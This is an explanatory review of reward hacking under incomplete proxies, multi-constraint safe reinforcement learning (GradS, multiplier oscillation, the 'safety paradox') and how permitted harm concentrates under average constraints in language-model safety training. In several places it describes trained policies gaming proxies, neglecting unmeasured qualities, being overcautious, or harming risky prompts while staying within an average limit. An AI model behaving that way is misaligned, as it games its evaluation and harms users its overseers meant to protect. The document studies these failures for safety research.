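Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically received no explicit incentives on sales or profit. They argue that a franchisee also owns the store's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, while a manager with a large sales bonus and no stake in that value would neglect it.

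For a trained policy, the comparison depends on how it behaves without further training. A robot controller that starts from random settings needs a reward to learn anything useful, so weak incentives would not help it. A language model that already writes carefully after earlier training is closer to the contractor, because further training could damage its good behaviour.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems. A system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and its evaluation covers only some of them. For a quality that the designer values at $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards at $r_i$, the system acts as if the weight were $s r_i + (1-s) w_i$, where $s$ is the share of its behaviour that follows the evaluation. For a quality outside the evaluation, the weight is only $(1-s) w_i$. Wang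 and Huang prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they would under the ideal division, and that the total value is below the ideal.

The comparison is with an ideal division of effort, and the model includes no untrained policy, so this doesn't show that training makes the outcome worse. Setting $s$ to zero doesn't supply an untrained policy, because $s = 0$ describes a system that already shares the designer's priorities exactly. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion weakens when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, and they leave experiments to future work.

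They also argue that evaluation tends to fall behind as systems gain tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds something to check. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 things to check and twenty give at least 210, so a team that doubles its checks when it doubles the tools covers a smaller share. However, this count weights everything equally, and a few checks may cover most of what matters.

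Measuring a quality doesn't guarantee that it gets enough effort either. Wang and Huang state that a measured quality receives more than the ideal effort whenever the evaluation overweights it, but this fails if the evaluation overweights another quality far more. Suppose three qualities each have a true value of 1, returns grow with the square root of effort, and $s$ is 0.5. If the evaluation gives the first a weight of 9, the second 1.4 and the third 0, the system spends 94% of its effort on the first, 5% on the second and 1% on the third. The ideal is a third each, so the second gets far too little even though the evaluation overweights it.

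### Optimising some attributes and not others

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) ask when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, such as revenue, diversity of content and well-being. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. People's true utility rises with every attribute, but all attributes draw on shared resources, so a state $s$ of the world is possible only if $c(s) \le 0$, where $c$ also rises with every attribute.

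The designer gives the system a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest. The system then changes the world step by step, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as the resources allow.

The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that the system could use to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not yet have maximized it.

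Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't necessarily bad. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, $x$ and $y$, that add up to at most 5. True utility is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$. Maximising the proxy pushes $x$ to its minimum, but each unit shifted from $x$ to $y$ raises true utility by 1, so the result also maximises true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy can cause arbitrarily large loss. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that stay within the resources and have a utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction then either exhausts the resources or brings utility below $u$. If and only if this condition holds, optimising any incomplete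 proxy eventually takes utility to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources used on it. They prove that compactness holds under three conditions. Each sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as its attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, and increasing any attribute always uses resources at some minimum rate. The system then keeps adding to what people already have plenty of by reducing things that are increasingly scarce.

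Their example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When the system optimises a proxy based on revenue and engagement, utility first rises and then falls. If the proxy is the sum of those two and no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement each end at about 7.1 and the other two end at zero. Utility is then 14.1, compared with 20 when all four are equal. People end up worse off only if utility started above 14.1.

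### A case with two attributes

Neth gives another example that is small enough to solve by hand. True utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, neither attribute can go below zero, and resources require that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best state has both attributes at about 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy sends $y$ to zero and $x$ to about 4.25, giving a utility of 4.25. Whether this helps or harms depends on the starting state. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both attributes start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2.

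Changing the floor of $y$ shows how much the result depends on it.

| Floor of $y$ | Final $x$ | Final $y$ | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −5 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 lets the system increase $x$ by only 0.07, while $y$ falls by 10. Under the assumption of complete optimisation, the system will accept any loss in $y$ that the floor permits in exchange for any gain in $x$, however small.

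The resource constraint matters just as much because it makes $x$ and $y$ compete, so lowering $y$ always frees resources for $x$. If $y$ used no resources, the system would have no reason to lower it. If work on $x$ also improved $y$, both would rise together. The theorems therefore assume that attributes are substitutes, but they can't show how often this is true.

### Objections to the theorems

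Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when proxies fail. It is too weak in one respect, because it holds in the example above, yet starting at 2 and 2 leads to an improvement. The theorem covers only cases where the floors are low enough, and in the real world they may not be.

It is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If true utility in the example is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $x + y$, losses can't be arbitrarily large, so the theorem doesn't apply. The system still goes to the same corner, with $y$ at zero, and people who started with $x$ and $y$ both at 3 are still worse off.

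Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance in its place. It requires that some attribute outside the proxy starts above its floor, and that every possible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the start. By the first theorem, completely optimising the proxy then leads to a state worse than the start. A start at 3 and 3 meets the condition because the best state with $y$ at zero has a utility of 4.25, which is lower than the start's, but a start at 2 and 2 does not meet it.

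Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the first theorem already shows that the attribute ends at its floor, and the condition is that every such state is worse than the starting state. But people can check the condition by judging whether completely losing something they now have would outweigh any gain in what the system optimises. They only need to rank states, without putting numbers on them. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible state keeps some unmentioned attribute above its floor. This guarantees that the result is worse than the best possible state, but not that it is worse than the starting state.

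Neth notes that a proxy may also include every attribute but weight them wrongly, a case that the model doesn't cover. In the two-attribute example, suppose the system maximises $x + qy$, where the correct value of $q$ is 1. It ends where $2^y = q \cdot 2^x$, which is $x = 4$ and $y = 2$ when $q$ is 0.25, and $x = 2$ and $y = 4$ when $q$ is 4. Utility is 6 in both cases, the same as at a starting point of $x = 3$ and $y = 3$. A system that starts there therefore leaves people no worse off as long as the weight is wrong by a factor of at most four in either direction.

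Larger errors do harm, but even a very small weight eventually stops the decline. With $q$ at 0.01, $y$ falls no further than about −2.3, however low its floor. Utility ends at about 2, well below its starting value, but if $y$ were left out altogether, utility would fall without limit as the floor was lowered. A rough measure of a neglected harm can therefore be much better than none, provided that it tracks the harm.

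### Policies that optimise only so far

A real policy is trained for a finite time, and its neural network can't represent every possible behaviour, so it may never reach the limit that the theorems describe. Neth also notes that the results hold in the long run and, without further assumptions about the path to that limit, don't show how quickly the outcome gets worse.

In the two-attribute example, $x$ and $y$ both start at 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. A system that wastes nothing first uses the spare 4 units to raise $x$ to 3.58, which raises utility from 6 to 6.58. After that, raising $x$ requires lowering $y$, and utility falls. It is back to 6 when $x$ reaches 4 and $y$ has dropped to 2. Training could therefore achieve four-fifths of the possible gain in the proxy without leaving the outcome worse than at the start.

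Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system is wasteful, meaning it may give up large amounts of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, even a short run can do harm, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume in some later results that the system is efficient. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee efficiency, since an unmeasured quantity can get worse by accident while the reward improves.

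The strength of optimisation also determines how much damage a rare error does. Suppose a policy produces each of 1,000 outcomes with equal probability, and a proxy scores 999 of them at 1 but mistakenly scores the worst one at 2. Complete optimisation produces the worst outcome every time. If training instead only multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^{k \times \text{score}}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the result depends on $k$. At $k = 1$, the worst outcome goes from 0.1% to 0.27% of cases. At $k = 7$, it makes up 52%. The proxy is equally accurate in both cases, so testing its accuracy on random outcomes would not reveal the difference.

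Floors should be checked separately for each cost. If a cost records how often something happens, as in the video-game experiments by Roy and colleagues, it is at its worst when the event happens at every step, so the measured loss is bounded. The damage may still be enormous if each event is severe. For a quantity that nobody measures, such as users' trust in a system, the floor may be unknown.

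### From objectives to limits

Both models concern what a system gets credit for, while a cap restricts what it may do. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, if $y$ is freedom from some harm, capping that harm raises the minimum value $y$ can take, even though the proxy still ignores $y$. The table of floors shows the effect of tightening the cap. With a floor from 2 to 4, complete optimisation of $x$ leaves a utility of at least 6, so people who started at 3 and 3 are no worse off. A floor above 4 lowers $x$ so much that they are worse off again.

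In this model, the first theorem implies that complete optimisation drives a third attribute to its floor if neither the proxy nor any cap includes it. This happens even before the designer caps anything, so a new cap on $y$ can't cause displacement onto that attribute. The cap can lower utility only by giving up too much of what the proxy rewards. The theorems support concern about a reward that leaves attributes out, but they don't show that adding a cap to such a reward is dangerous.

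In the example with A, B and C, by contrast, harm 2 is zero until a cap on harm 1 makes B attractive. A new cap is therefore most likely to do damage when an unmeasured harm is still low because the policy doesn't yet gain from causing it. If the harm is already near its worst, the cap can't increase it much.

The multitask model carries over more directly because its condition applies to small changes and includes the cross-effect. One difference is that a bonus keeps attracting effort as long as it pays, whereas a cap stops influencing the policy once the policy is well within it.

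Limits can also protect work that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it. They conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most when the main work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission should therefore be freer to do personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. Similarly, the designer of a trained policy can cap a behaviour that competes with an unmeasured quality, for example by limiting the length of answers when padding makes them less clear. The designer doesn't need a score for clarity, but does need to know that padding reduces it.

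## How several constraints pull on one policy during training

With both harms capped, the best policy in the example with A, B and C uses C for 60% of tasks. A policy in training has to reach that mixture through many small steps, and the constraints affect those steps as well as the final policy. Each step changes the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its action probabilities. For every cost, training estimates a gradient, which lists how quickly the cost rises with each parameter. Moving the parameters against the gradient lowers that cost, but may raise another.

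### Redundant, conflicting and independent constraints

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify pairs of constraints by the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\nabla J_{C_i} \cdot \nabla J_{C_j}}{\lVert \nabla J_{C_i} \rVert \, \lVert \nabla J_{C_j} \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two constraints are redundant if the cosine is at least a chosen cutoff $\kappa$, conflicting if it is at most $-\sigma$ for another cutoff $\sigma$, and independent if it is close to 0.

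Their example is a self-driving car that must stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation they describe, lane keeping and collision avoidance are redundant, but lane keeping conflicts with the minimum speed, presumably because a slower car stays in its lane more easily.

These labels depend on the current policy, so they can change during training. The example with A, B and C shows by how much. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per option and picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. The gradients of harm 1 and harm 2 then have these cosines:

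| A | B | C | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0% | −1 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.42 |

While the policy uses only A and B, using one less means using the other more, so the two limits conflict completely. Once C handles most tasks, moving the rest to C lowers both harms, and the limits start to become redundant. An engineer who measured the cosine only at the end of training would find the limits almost independent and miss the earlier conflict.

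Redundant constraints can make a policy overcautious. Suppose an engineer caps collisions twice, using two sensors that record the same crashes. Each cap's multiplier rises as fast as a single one would, so the total penalty for a crash rises twice as fast and is more likely to overshoot. The final solution is unaffected, because the two multipliers can add up to the correct penalty, and Yao and colleagues accept that averaging the gradients should lead to the best policy. But a policy learns from its own experience, and if the penalty is too high early in training, the policy may stop trying the behaviour that earns reward before it has learned to do it safely.

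Conflicting constraints can trap a policy near its starting point. Suppose a policy uses A for 20% of tasks, B for 79% and C for 1%. The gradients of the two harms each have a length of about 0.23 but point in almost exactly opposite directions, so their sum has a length of only 0.013. If the multipliers are equal, the two pushes nearly cancel. The remaining push is towards C, but it is weak because the policy uses C so rarely. Yao and colleagues describe a similar trap in robot tasks, where strong opposing gradients push a policy back when it moves away from its starting behaviour.

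### Four ways to combine the gradients

Yao and colleagues write the constraints' contribution to each training step as a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i \lambda_i \nabla J_{C_i}$, and compare four ways of choosing the weights $w_i$.

The usual way to combine constraints during training is to give each one a weight of 1 and add their gradients. This uses all the information, but it counts redundant constraints repeatedly and lets the gradients of conflicting constraints cancel.

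Another method, adapted from an algorithm called CRPO, picks one constraint at random for each step and ignores the others. Opposing gradients are then never combined in the same step, and the randomness helps the policy explore. But a harm with many constraints takes up most of the steps. If eight of ten constraints limit speed, 80% of the steps will be about speed.

A stricter rule penalises only the constraint that the policy currently violates most. Penalties for redundant constraints then no longer add up, but when constraints conflict, training may push the policy back and forth as the worst violation changes.

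The fourth way is the paper's own proposal, Gradient Shaping (GradS). At each step, it does the following:

1. It puts the constraints in a random order and places the first in a candidate set.
2. It goes through the others in turn, and adds each one only if it is neither redundant nor in conflict with any constraint already in the set.
3. It picks one constraint at random from the set.
4. It multiplies that constraint's gradient by the size of the set divided by the total number of constraints.

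In the car example, suppose GradS considers the constraints in the random order lane keeping, collision avoidance, minimum speed. It adds lane keeping to the set, then leaves out collision avoidance as redundant and minimum speed as conflicting. The policy then takes a step based on lane keeping alone, at a third of the usual strength. The next order may start with minimum speed, so no constraint is permanently excluded. If there are eight similar limits on speed and two independent limits on other harms, GradS treats the eight as one and gives each kind of harm a third of the steps.

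GradS also pushes the policy less strongly than the usual method of adding the constraint gradients. If three constraints have identical gradients, their sum is three times a single gradient, while GradS uses a third of one. The multipliers can compensate by rising further.

Yao and colleagues tested the four methods on simulated robots. In the Circle tasks, a robot earned reward for following a circular path and incurred one cost for crossing a boundary and another for going too fast. Harder versions added a cost for going too slowly, which is likely to conflict with the limit on high speed. The table gives the average reward over four underlying learning algorithms, with the normalised cost in brackets. The normalised cost is the largest ratio of any cost to its threshold, so its limit is 1.

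| Method | Drone, two costs | Ball, three costs | Car, three costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all | 230 (0.84) | 164 (1.68) | 22 (2.94) |
| Random choice | 425 (2.21) | 504 (2.92) | 213 (1.44) |
| Worst violation | 242 (0.84) | 99 (1.81) | 5 (2.73) |
| GradS | 367 (0.92) | 293 (0.77) | 197 (0.72) |

Random choice earned the most reward in all three tasks but far exceeded the cost limits. With three costs, adding all the gradients and penalising the worst violation both did badly on reward and safety, which fits the idea of a trap. Only GradS kept its average cost within the limit in all three tasks while still earning high reward.

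The redundancy explanation fits the drone results less well. Adding all the gradients left 16% of the limit unused and earned much less reward than GradS, as an overcautious policy would. But penalising the worst violation had the same average cost and earned only 12 more, even though it never adds redundant gradients. Double counting therefore can't fully explain the low reward.

The averages also hide large differences between the underlying algorithms. In the Ball task with three costs, SAC-Lag earned almost no reward when it added all the gradients, and it exceeded three times the limit. With GradS, it earned 253 at 0.14 times the limit. DDPG-Lag earned 355 with added gradients and 395 with GradS, both at 1.04 times the limit, so the conflict between gradients seems to have hurt it much less.

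GradS didn't succeed everywhere. In the Ball task with two costs, its average cost was 10% over the limit. In a task where a simulated car had to reach a goal under three costs, it stayed just within the limit, but its reward was only 2.2, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Random choice got a reward of 9.8 in that task, but its cost was nearly twice the limit.

A further test added constraints to the Ball task, using new speed limits and boundaries close to the existing ones. GradS performed consistently as the number of constraints grew, while the other methods failed to learn safe policies. The test suits GradS particularly well because GradS removes near-duplicates. GradS also has to compare pairs of gradients, which Yao and colleagues give as its main limitation. The number of pairs rises from 45 with ten constraints to 4,950 with a hundred.

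The theoretical guarantee for GradS is weak. Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared length of the constraint gradient during training. This average should approach zero if the policy settles. But the limit includes $G^2$ times the average number of constraints removed per step, where $G$ is the maximum gradient length that the proof allows for a single cost. If GradS removes an average of one or more constraints per step, this term is at least $G^2$, so the result adds little to the assumption that no single cost's gradient is longer than $G$. The main evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

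### Conflicts between reward and safety

GradS compares constraints only with one another. Much of the later work also covers the reward, which is usually what pushes a policy towards its limits. Fan and colleagues define gradient conflict near an active constraint as a positive dot product between the reward gradient and the cost gradient, which means that a small step along the reward gradient also increases the cost.

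In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) reduce the weight of the reward when danger is near. They point out that a weighted sum can let some constraints overshadow others, while switching abruptly between reward and safety makes the gradient estimates noisier. Their method multiplies the reward part of each update by $e^{-\kappa \sum_i Q_i}$, where $Q_i$ is the predicted future cost under constraint $i$ and $\kappa$ sets how fast the weight falls. If $\kappa$ is 1, a total predicted cost of 0.1 leaves 90% of the weight on reward, and a total of 2 leaves 14%. The method worked best when combined with an existing one that trains a separate policy for getting out of danger. It reduced collisions by 33% for a simulated four-legged robot among moving obstacles, and at least halved violations in a driving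 simulator, without much loss of reward.

The hard switch that Zhou and colleagues avoid can also waste data. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) considers a rule that improves task performance when the policy meets its safety condition and otherwise only reduces violations. Under this rule, one violating state in a batch makes the update discard the task information from all the safe states. The paper instead applies the switch to each state separately. The policy keeps learning the task from safe states, and this part of the update is approximately perpendicular to the constraint gradients, so to a first approximation it doesn't change the constrained quantities.

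A multiplier that is too low for the current policy can let both reward and risk rise. Suppose reward rises fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$ and risk falls fastest in the direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$. With a multiplier of 0.5 on the second direction, their sum is $(0.7, 0.4)$. Its dot product with the reward direction is 0.7, so reward rises, but its dot product with the direction of falling risk is −0.1, so risk rises too. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) therefore requires exploration in unsafe regions to follow a direction that improves both, rather than the plain sum. In safe regions it follows the reward alone.

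Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, find such a direction by removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the calculation above, the two directions become $(0.64, 0.48)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. The new reward direction leaves risk unchanged to a first approximation, and the new safety direction does the same for reward, so any mixture of the two improves both reward and safety. Hao and colleagues prove that every such step raises reward and lowers risk if the step is small enough and the gradients are exact, though real training only has estimates of the gradients.

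Their method combines all the constraints into one measure of risk that gives the most weight to the largest violation. This settles conflicts between reward and combined risk, but two constraints may still conflict within that measure. On an emergency-braking problem, the trained policy stayed safe when started from every state tested, and its result fell short of the exact optimum by 1.05% on average. On four other simulated control problems, the method produced few violations and competitive rewards.

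Some methods correct actions instead of training updates. ATACOM, a safety layer for robots, shrinks the part of each action that is perpendicular to a nearby constraint boundary. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that this also shrinks movements away from the boundary, so a robot that gets close has trouble leaving. Several constraints make this worse, because together they can restrict most of the available movements. Their version ignores a constraint unless the action would move the robot towards its boundary. They report much faster learning and, in some tasks, better final performance. The safety guarantee is the same as ATACOM's, but it assumes a perfect model of the robot and its constraints.

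### Oscillating multipliers and impossible limits

Even a single multiplier tends to overshoot. Several multipliers also interfere with one another, because the correct value of each depends on which other constraints bind. In the example with A, B and C, the cap on harm 2 raised the multiplier on harm 1 from 2 to 6.

In this example, both harms are capped at 0.2, both multipliers start at zero, and the step size is 1. In each round, the policy picks the option with the highest net reward for every task, and then the multipliers update. The policy picks A for three rounds, which raises the first multiplier to 2.4 and makes B the better choice. One round of B raises the second multiplier to 0.8 and makes A the better choice again. The policy keeps alternating between A and B while both multipliers climb, and it first picks C in round 18, when they have reached 6.6 and 4.2. Over the first 17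 rounds, harm 1 averages 0.59 and harm 2 averages 0.41, both more than twice the limit.

The correct values are 6 and 4, so the multipliers have just overshot when the policy first uses the harmless option. With a smaller step size, they would overshoot less but take longer to rise. A real policy changes more gradually than this one, which makes the swings smaller. But while C looks worse than both A and B, each multiplier mainly shifts tasks from one harm to the other.

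A multiplier can also grow far beyond any useful value. Engineers call this integral windup, in which the sum of past errors becomes so large that the controller takes a long time to recover. *Hazard Compression*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a task in which the multiplier diverged this way. Phasing the multiplier in gradually and limiting the size of each training update recovered 99.6% of the reward earned without constraints and reduced the cost by 76%.

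If no policy can meet all the limits, the multipliers can't converge. Suppose the engineer caps both harms at 0.2 and, because C earns so little, also limits C to 50% of tasks. The three shares have to add up to 100%, but the limits allow only 90%. Any policy's excesses over the three limits, counting unused parts of a limit as negative, therefore add up to 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the sum of the multipliers rises by at least 0.05 at every update. The penalties eventually outweigh the reward, and training mainly trades violations of one limit against violations of another. More training can't resolve the conflict, so someone has to decide which limit to relax.

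A policy may also break several limits that could all be met together, while each correction worsens another violation. The Safe Distributional Actor-Critic, an algorithm from 2023, handles this case by considering all the constraint gradients together. *CORMA* (2026) describes the algorithm as solving a quadratic programme to project an unsafe policy into the set of policies that meet the limits. A projection finds the nearest point in a set, so the algorithm aims to repair all the violations with the smallest possible change. Yao and colleagues object that the method works only with learning algorithms that limit how far the policy can move at each step.

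Magliano and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when a robot's constraints are compatible. In many practical cases, their method works only if the number of active constraints is no greater than the number of independent ways the robot can move. A robot arm with seven joints could then handle at most seven active constraints at once.

### A learner that switches for ever

Endless switching can occur without multipliers and with only one constraint. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives a small example. A system starts with a failure state on its left and a middle position on its right. It can try to go left or right, but 30% of the time it moves the opposite way. From the middle position, it reaches a goal 30% of the time and returns to the start 70% of the time. The system loses one point per move,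 so short episodes score best, even if they end in failure, and trying to go left always scores better. The constraint limits the probability of failure to 85%.

The learner estimates the risk of each action, assuming it will follow its current policy afterwards. It then switches to the best-scoring action whose estimated risk is within the limit.

| Current policy | Estimated risk of left | Estimated risk of right | New policy |
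|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Always left |
| Always left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Always right |

The figure of 0.82 is correct for going left once and right on every later visit. But the learner then adopts left for every visit, which has a risk of 0.89 and breaks the limit. It goes back to right, finds again that going left once would be safe enough, and repeats these two steps forever.

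In Lee and colleagues' solution, the learner permanently excludes left once that action has exceeded the limit, and settles on right. However, the learner might rule out a good action because of a random starting value. Their full method therefore begins with the probability of failing within one step, which doesn't depend on the later policy, and then extends the horizon step by step. An action has to stay within the limit at every horizon.

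On a larger grid with a cliff, where half the moves went in a random direction, the simple method kept switching and classified its policy as safe when it wasn't, for a wide range of limits around 0.8. The new method settled and had no such violations, but it can be more cautious than necessary because it excludes any action classified as unsafe at even one horizon.

The switching arises partly because Lee and colleagues require a policy without randomness, which they consider easier to explain. In the small example, a policy that tried to go left on 82% of its visits to the start would have a failure probability of exactly 85%. It would still meet the limit, and it would finish sooner on average than the policy that always goes right.

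### How enforcement changes the training data

As a policy that learns from its own behaviour becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from and may lose the ability to recognise danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) described this problem in systems that learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience in which new records replace old ones. Once the system had avoided a catastrophe for long enough, the last records of it disappeared from the buffer, and nothing kept the policy from drifting back. Even a very large penalty didn't help, because the buffer no longer held any examples to which it applied. The paper trained a separate model on stored examples of safe and dangerous states to predict danger, and added a penalty for the danger it predicted. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) similarly kept safe and unsafe experience in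 separate buffers, so that training could draw on the rare unsafe examples more often.

These remedies preserve old examples, but a policy that keeps changing also needs new ones. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call the resulting cycle the safety paradox. Many algorithms learn a function that predicts, for each state, whether the current policy will eventually break a constraint. One version has the value

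$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 10 steps away gives a value of 0.90, while one 500 steps away gives 0.007, which is hard to tell from zero.

Yang and colleagues prove that if the system estimates this value from $K$ sampled runs, the average relative error is at most

$$\frac{|\ln \gamma|\,s_N}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln \gamma)^2\,s_N^2}{\gamma^{m_N}}$$

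where $m_N$ and $s_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$. Take 100 runs and $\gamma = 0.99$. If violations come after 10 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the error is at most 0.8%. If they come after 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 50, the upper limit is 74%. Yang and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, a safer policy has a larger standard deviation, so the upper limit rises as the policy improves.

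An increase in the largest possible error doesn't prove that the actual error increases. The result about the standard deviation also applies only to states from which the policy will eventually break the constraint, and only if each step brings it closer to a violation at least half the time. This excludes policies that mostly move away from danger, which are the ones an engineer wants. The theory therefore makes the paradox plausible, but the case that it matters in practice depends on experiments.

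In those experiments, a second policy was designed to break the constraint while staying close to the main one. Whenever more than 95% of recent states looked safe, it collected half of the new data. The total amount of data stayed the same, and a correction to the weights accounted for the data that came from the second policy. Yang and colleagues compared training with and without the second policy in 14 simulated robot environments.

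Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all environments near the end of training, and the constraint cost still jumped from time to time. With it, the share was about ten times higher in most environments. In the four environments where Yang and colleagues measured prediction errors, the errors were much smaller with the second policy, and the main policy's violations fell to near zero. Reward was almost the same with and without the second policy. The method is meant for simulators, where deliberate violations do no damage. A team training a robot in the real world would have to cause harm to get the same data.

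Training on synthetic data can worsen the loss of examples. Some systems train a generative model on their past experience and use it to produce synthetic experience. *Hazard Compression* found that, as a multiplier suppressed violations, dangerous events vanished from the stored data, and the generative model forgot them each time it was retrained. Its score on a probe of how well it reproduced hazards fell from 13.3% to 0.6%. A separate memory for rare dangerous events brought the score back to 8.6% and reduced violations by 99.8% on a task with a speed limit. The score stayed high in the task where the multiplier diverged, so the two measurements together can help an engineer distinguish forgetting from a diverging multiplier.

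One constraint could also keep the policy from gathering the data it needs to satisfy another. A robot that has to move slowly will seldom collide with anything, so it gathers few examples of collisions. If an engineer later raises the speed limit, the collision constraint still applies, but the robot has little or no experience from which to predict collisions at higher speeds. Redundant constraints are the most likely to cause this, since each one makes violations of the other rarer.

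Avoiding all violations during training requires prior knowledge. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that, with high probability, never run a policy that breaks a limit. They start from a known policy strictly within every limit, such as a conservative rule-based driving controller, and explore outwards using pessimistic estimates of the constrained quantities. Running only policies already known to be safe may not provide enough data to find the best safe one. If no safe policy is known in advance, the algorithms must find one by trial and commit some violations, but the total stays below a fixed amount however long training continues.

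## How harm moves around inside a single constraint

A policy that meets its limit can still spread the permitted harm in many ways, because an average doesn't record which tasks, moments or people the harm falls on. Suppose a language model answers a mix of prompts, and a cost model gives each answer a score that is negative if the answer is safe and positive if it is harmful. The limit requires an average score of at most 0, as in Safe RLHF, a 2023 training method for language models. If 90% of prompts get safe answers that score −1, and the other 10% are risky prompts with harmful answers that score +5, the average is

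$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 5 = -0.4$$

The policy meets the limit even though it gives a harmful answer to every risky prompt. Those answers could score as high as +9 before the average went above 0.

Extra caution on harmless prompts allows even more harm elsewhere. If the safe answers scored −2 instead of −1, the harmful ones could reach +18. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, and warn that it can make a model too restrictive on some prompts while it stays unsafe on others. Safety compensation requires costs that can be negative. If a cost only counts how often a harm occurs, extra caution doesn't allow more harm elsewhere, but the policy can still distribute the permitted harm unevenly across prompts.

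### Where the allowance goes

In the example with options A, B and C, a cap of 0.2 on harm 1 let the policy use A for 20% of tasks. It didn't matter which 20%, because all tasks were alike. Now suppose a fifth of tasks are urgent, and A earns 14 on urgent tasks and 9 on the rest, which still averages 10. B and C earn 8 and 4 on every task, as before. The best policy under the cap uses A for all the urgent tasks and B for everything else, so the people with urgent tasks bear all of harm 1. This policy earns 9.2 per task, compared with 8.4 if it used A for a random fifth.

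Harm concentrates in certain tasks because a single multiplier sets the same penalty per unit of harm on every task. A more harmful answer is worth the penalty only if the reward it adds, divided by the harm it adds, exceeds the multiplier. The best policy therefore allows harm first on the tasks where it adds the most reward per unit, then on tasks where it adds less, until it reaches the limit on harm.

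Language-model training usually also penalises departure from a reference policy, which softens this effect. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that the best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $c$ the cost and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for departure. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the same for every prompt. If the reference policy uses A and B equally often and never C, and $\beta$ is 2, a multiplier of about 5.3 brings harm 1 down to 0.2. The policy then uses A for 59% of urgent tasks and 10% of the others.

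Concentrating harm isn't always a problem. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so a carbon cap should allow emissions where they are most profitable. Concentration is a problem when the same few people bear the harm each time, or when damage grows faster than the measured cost.

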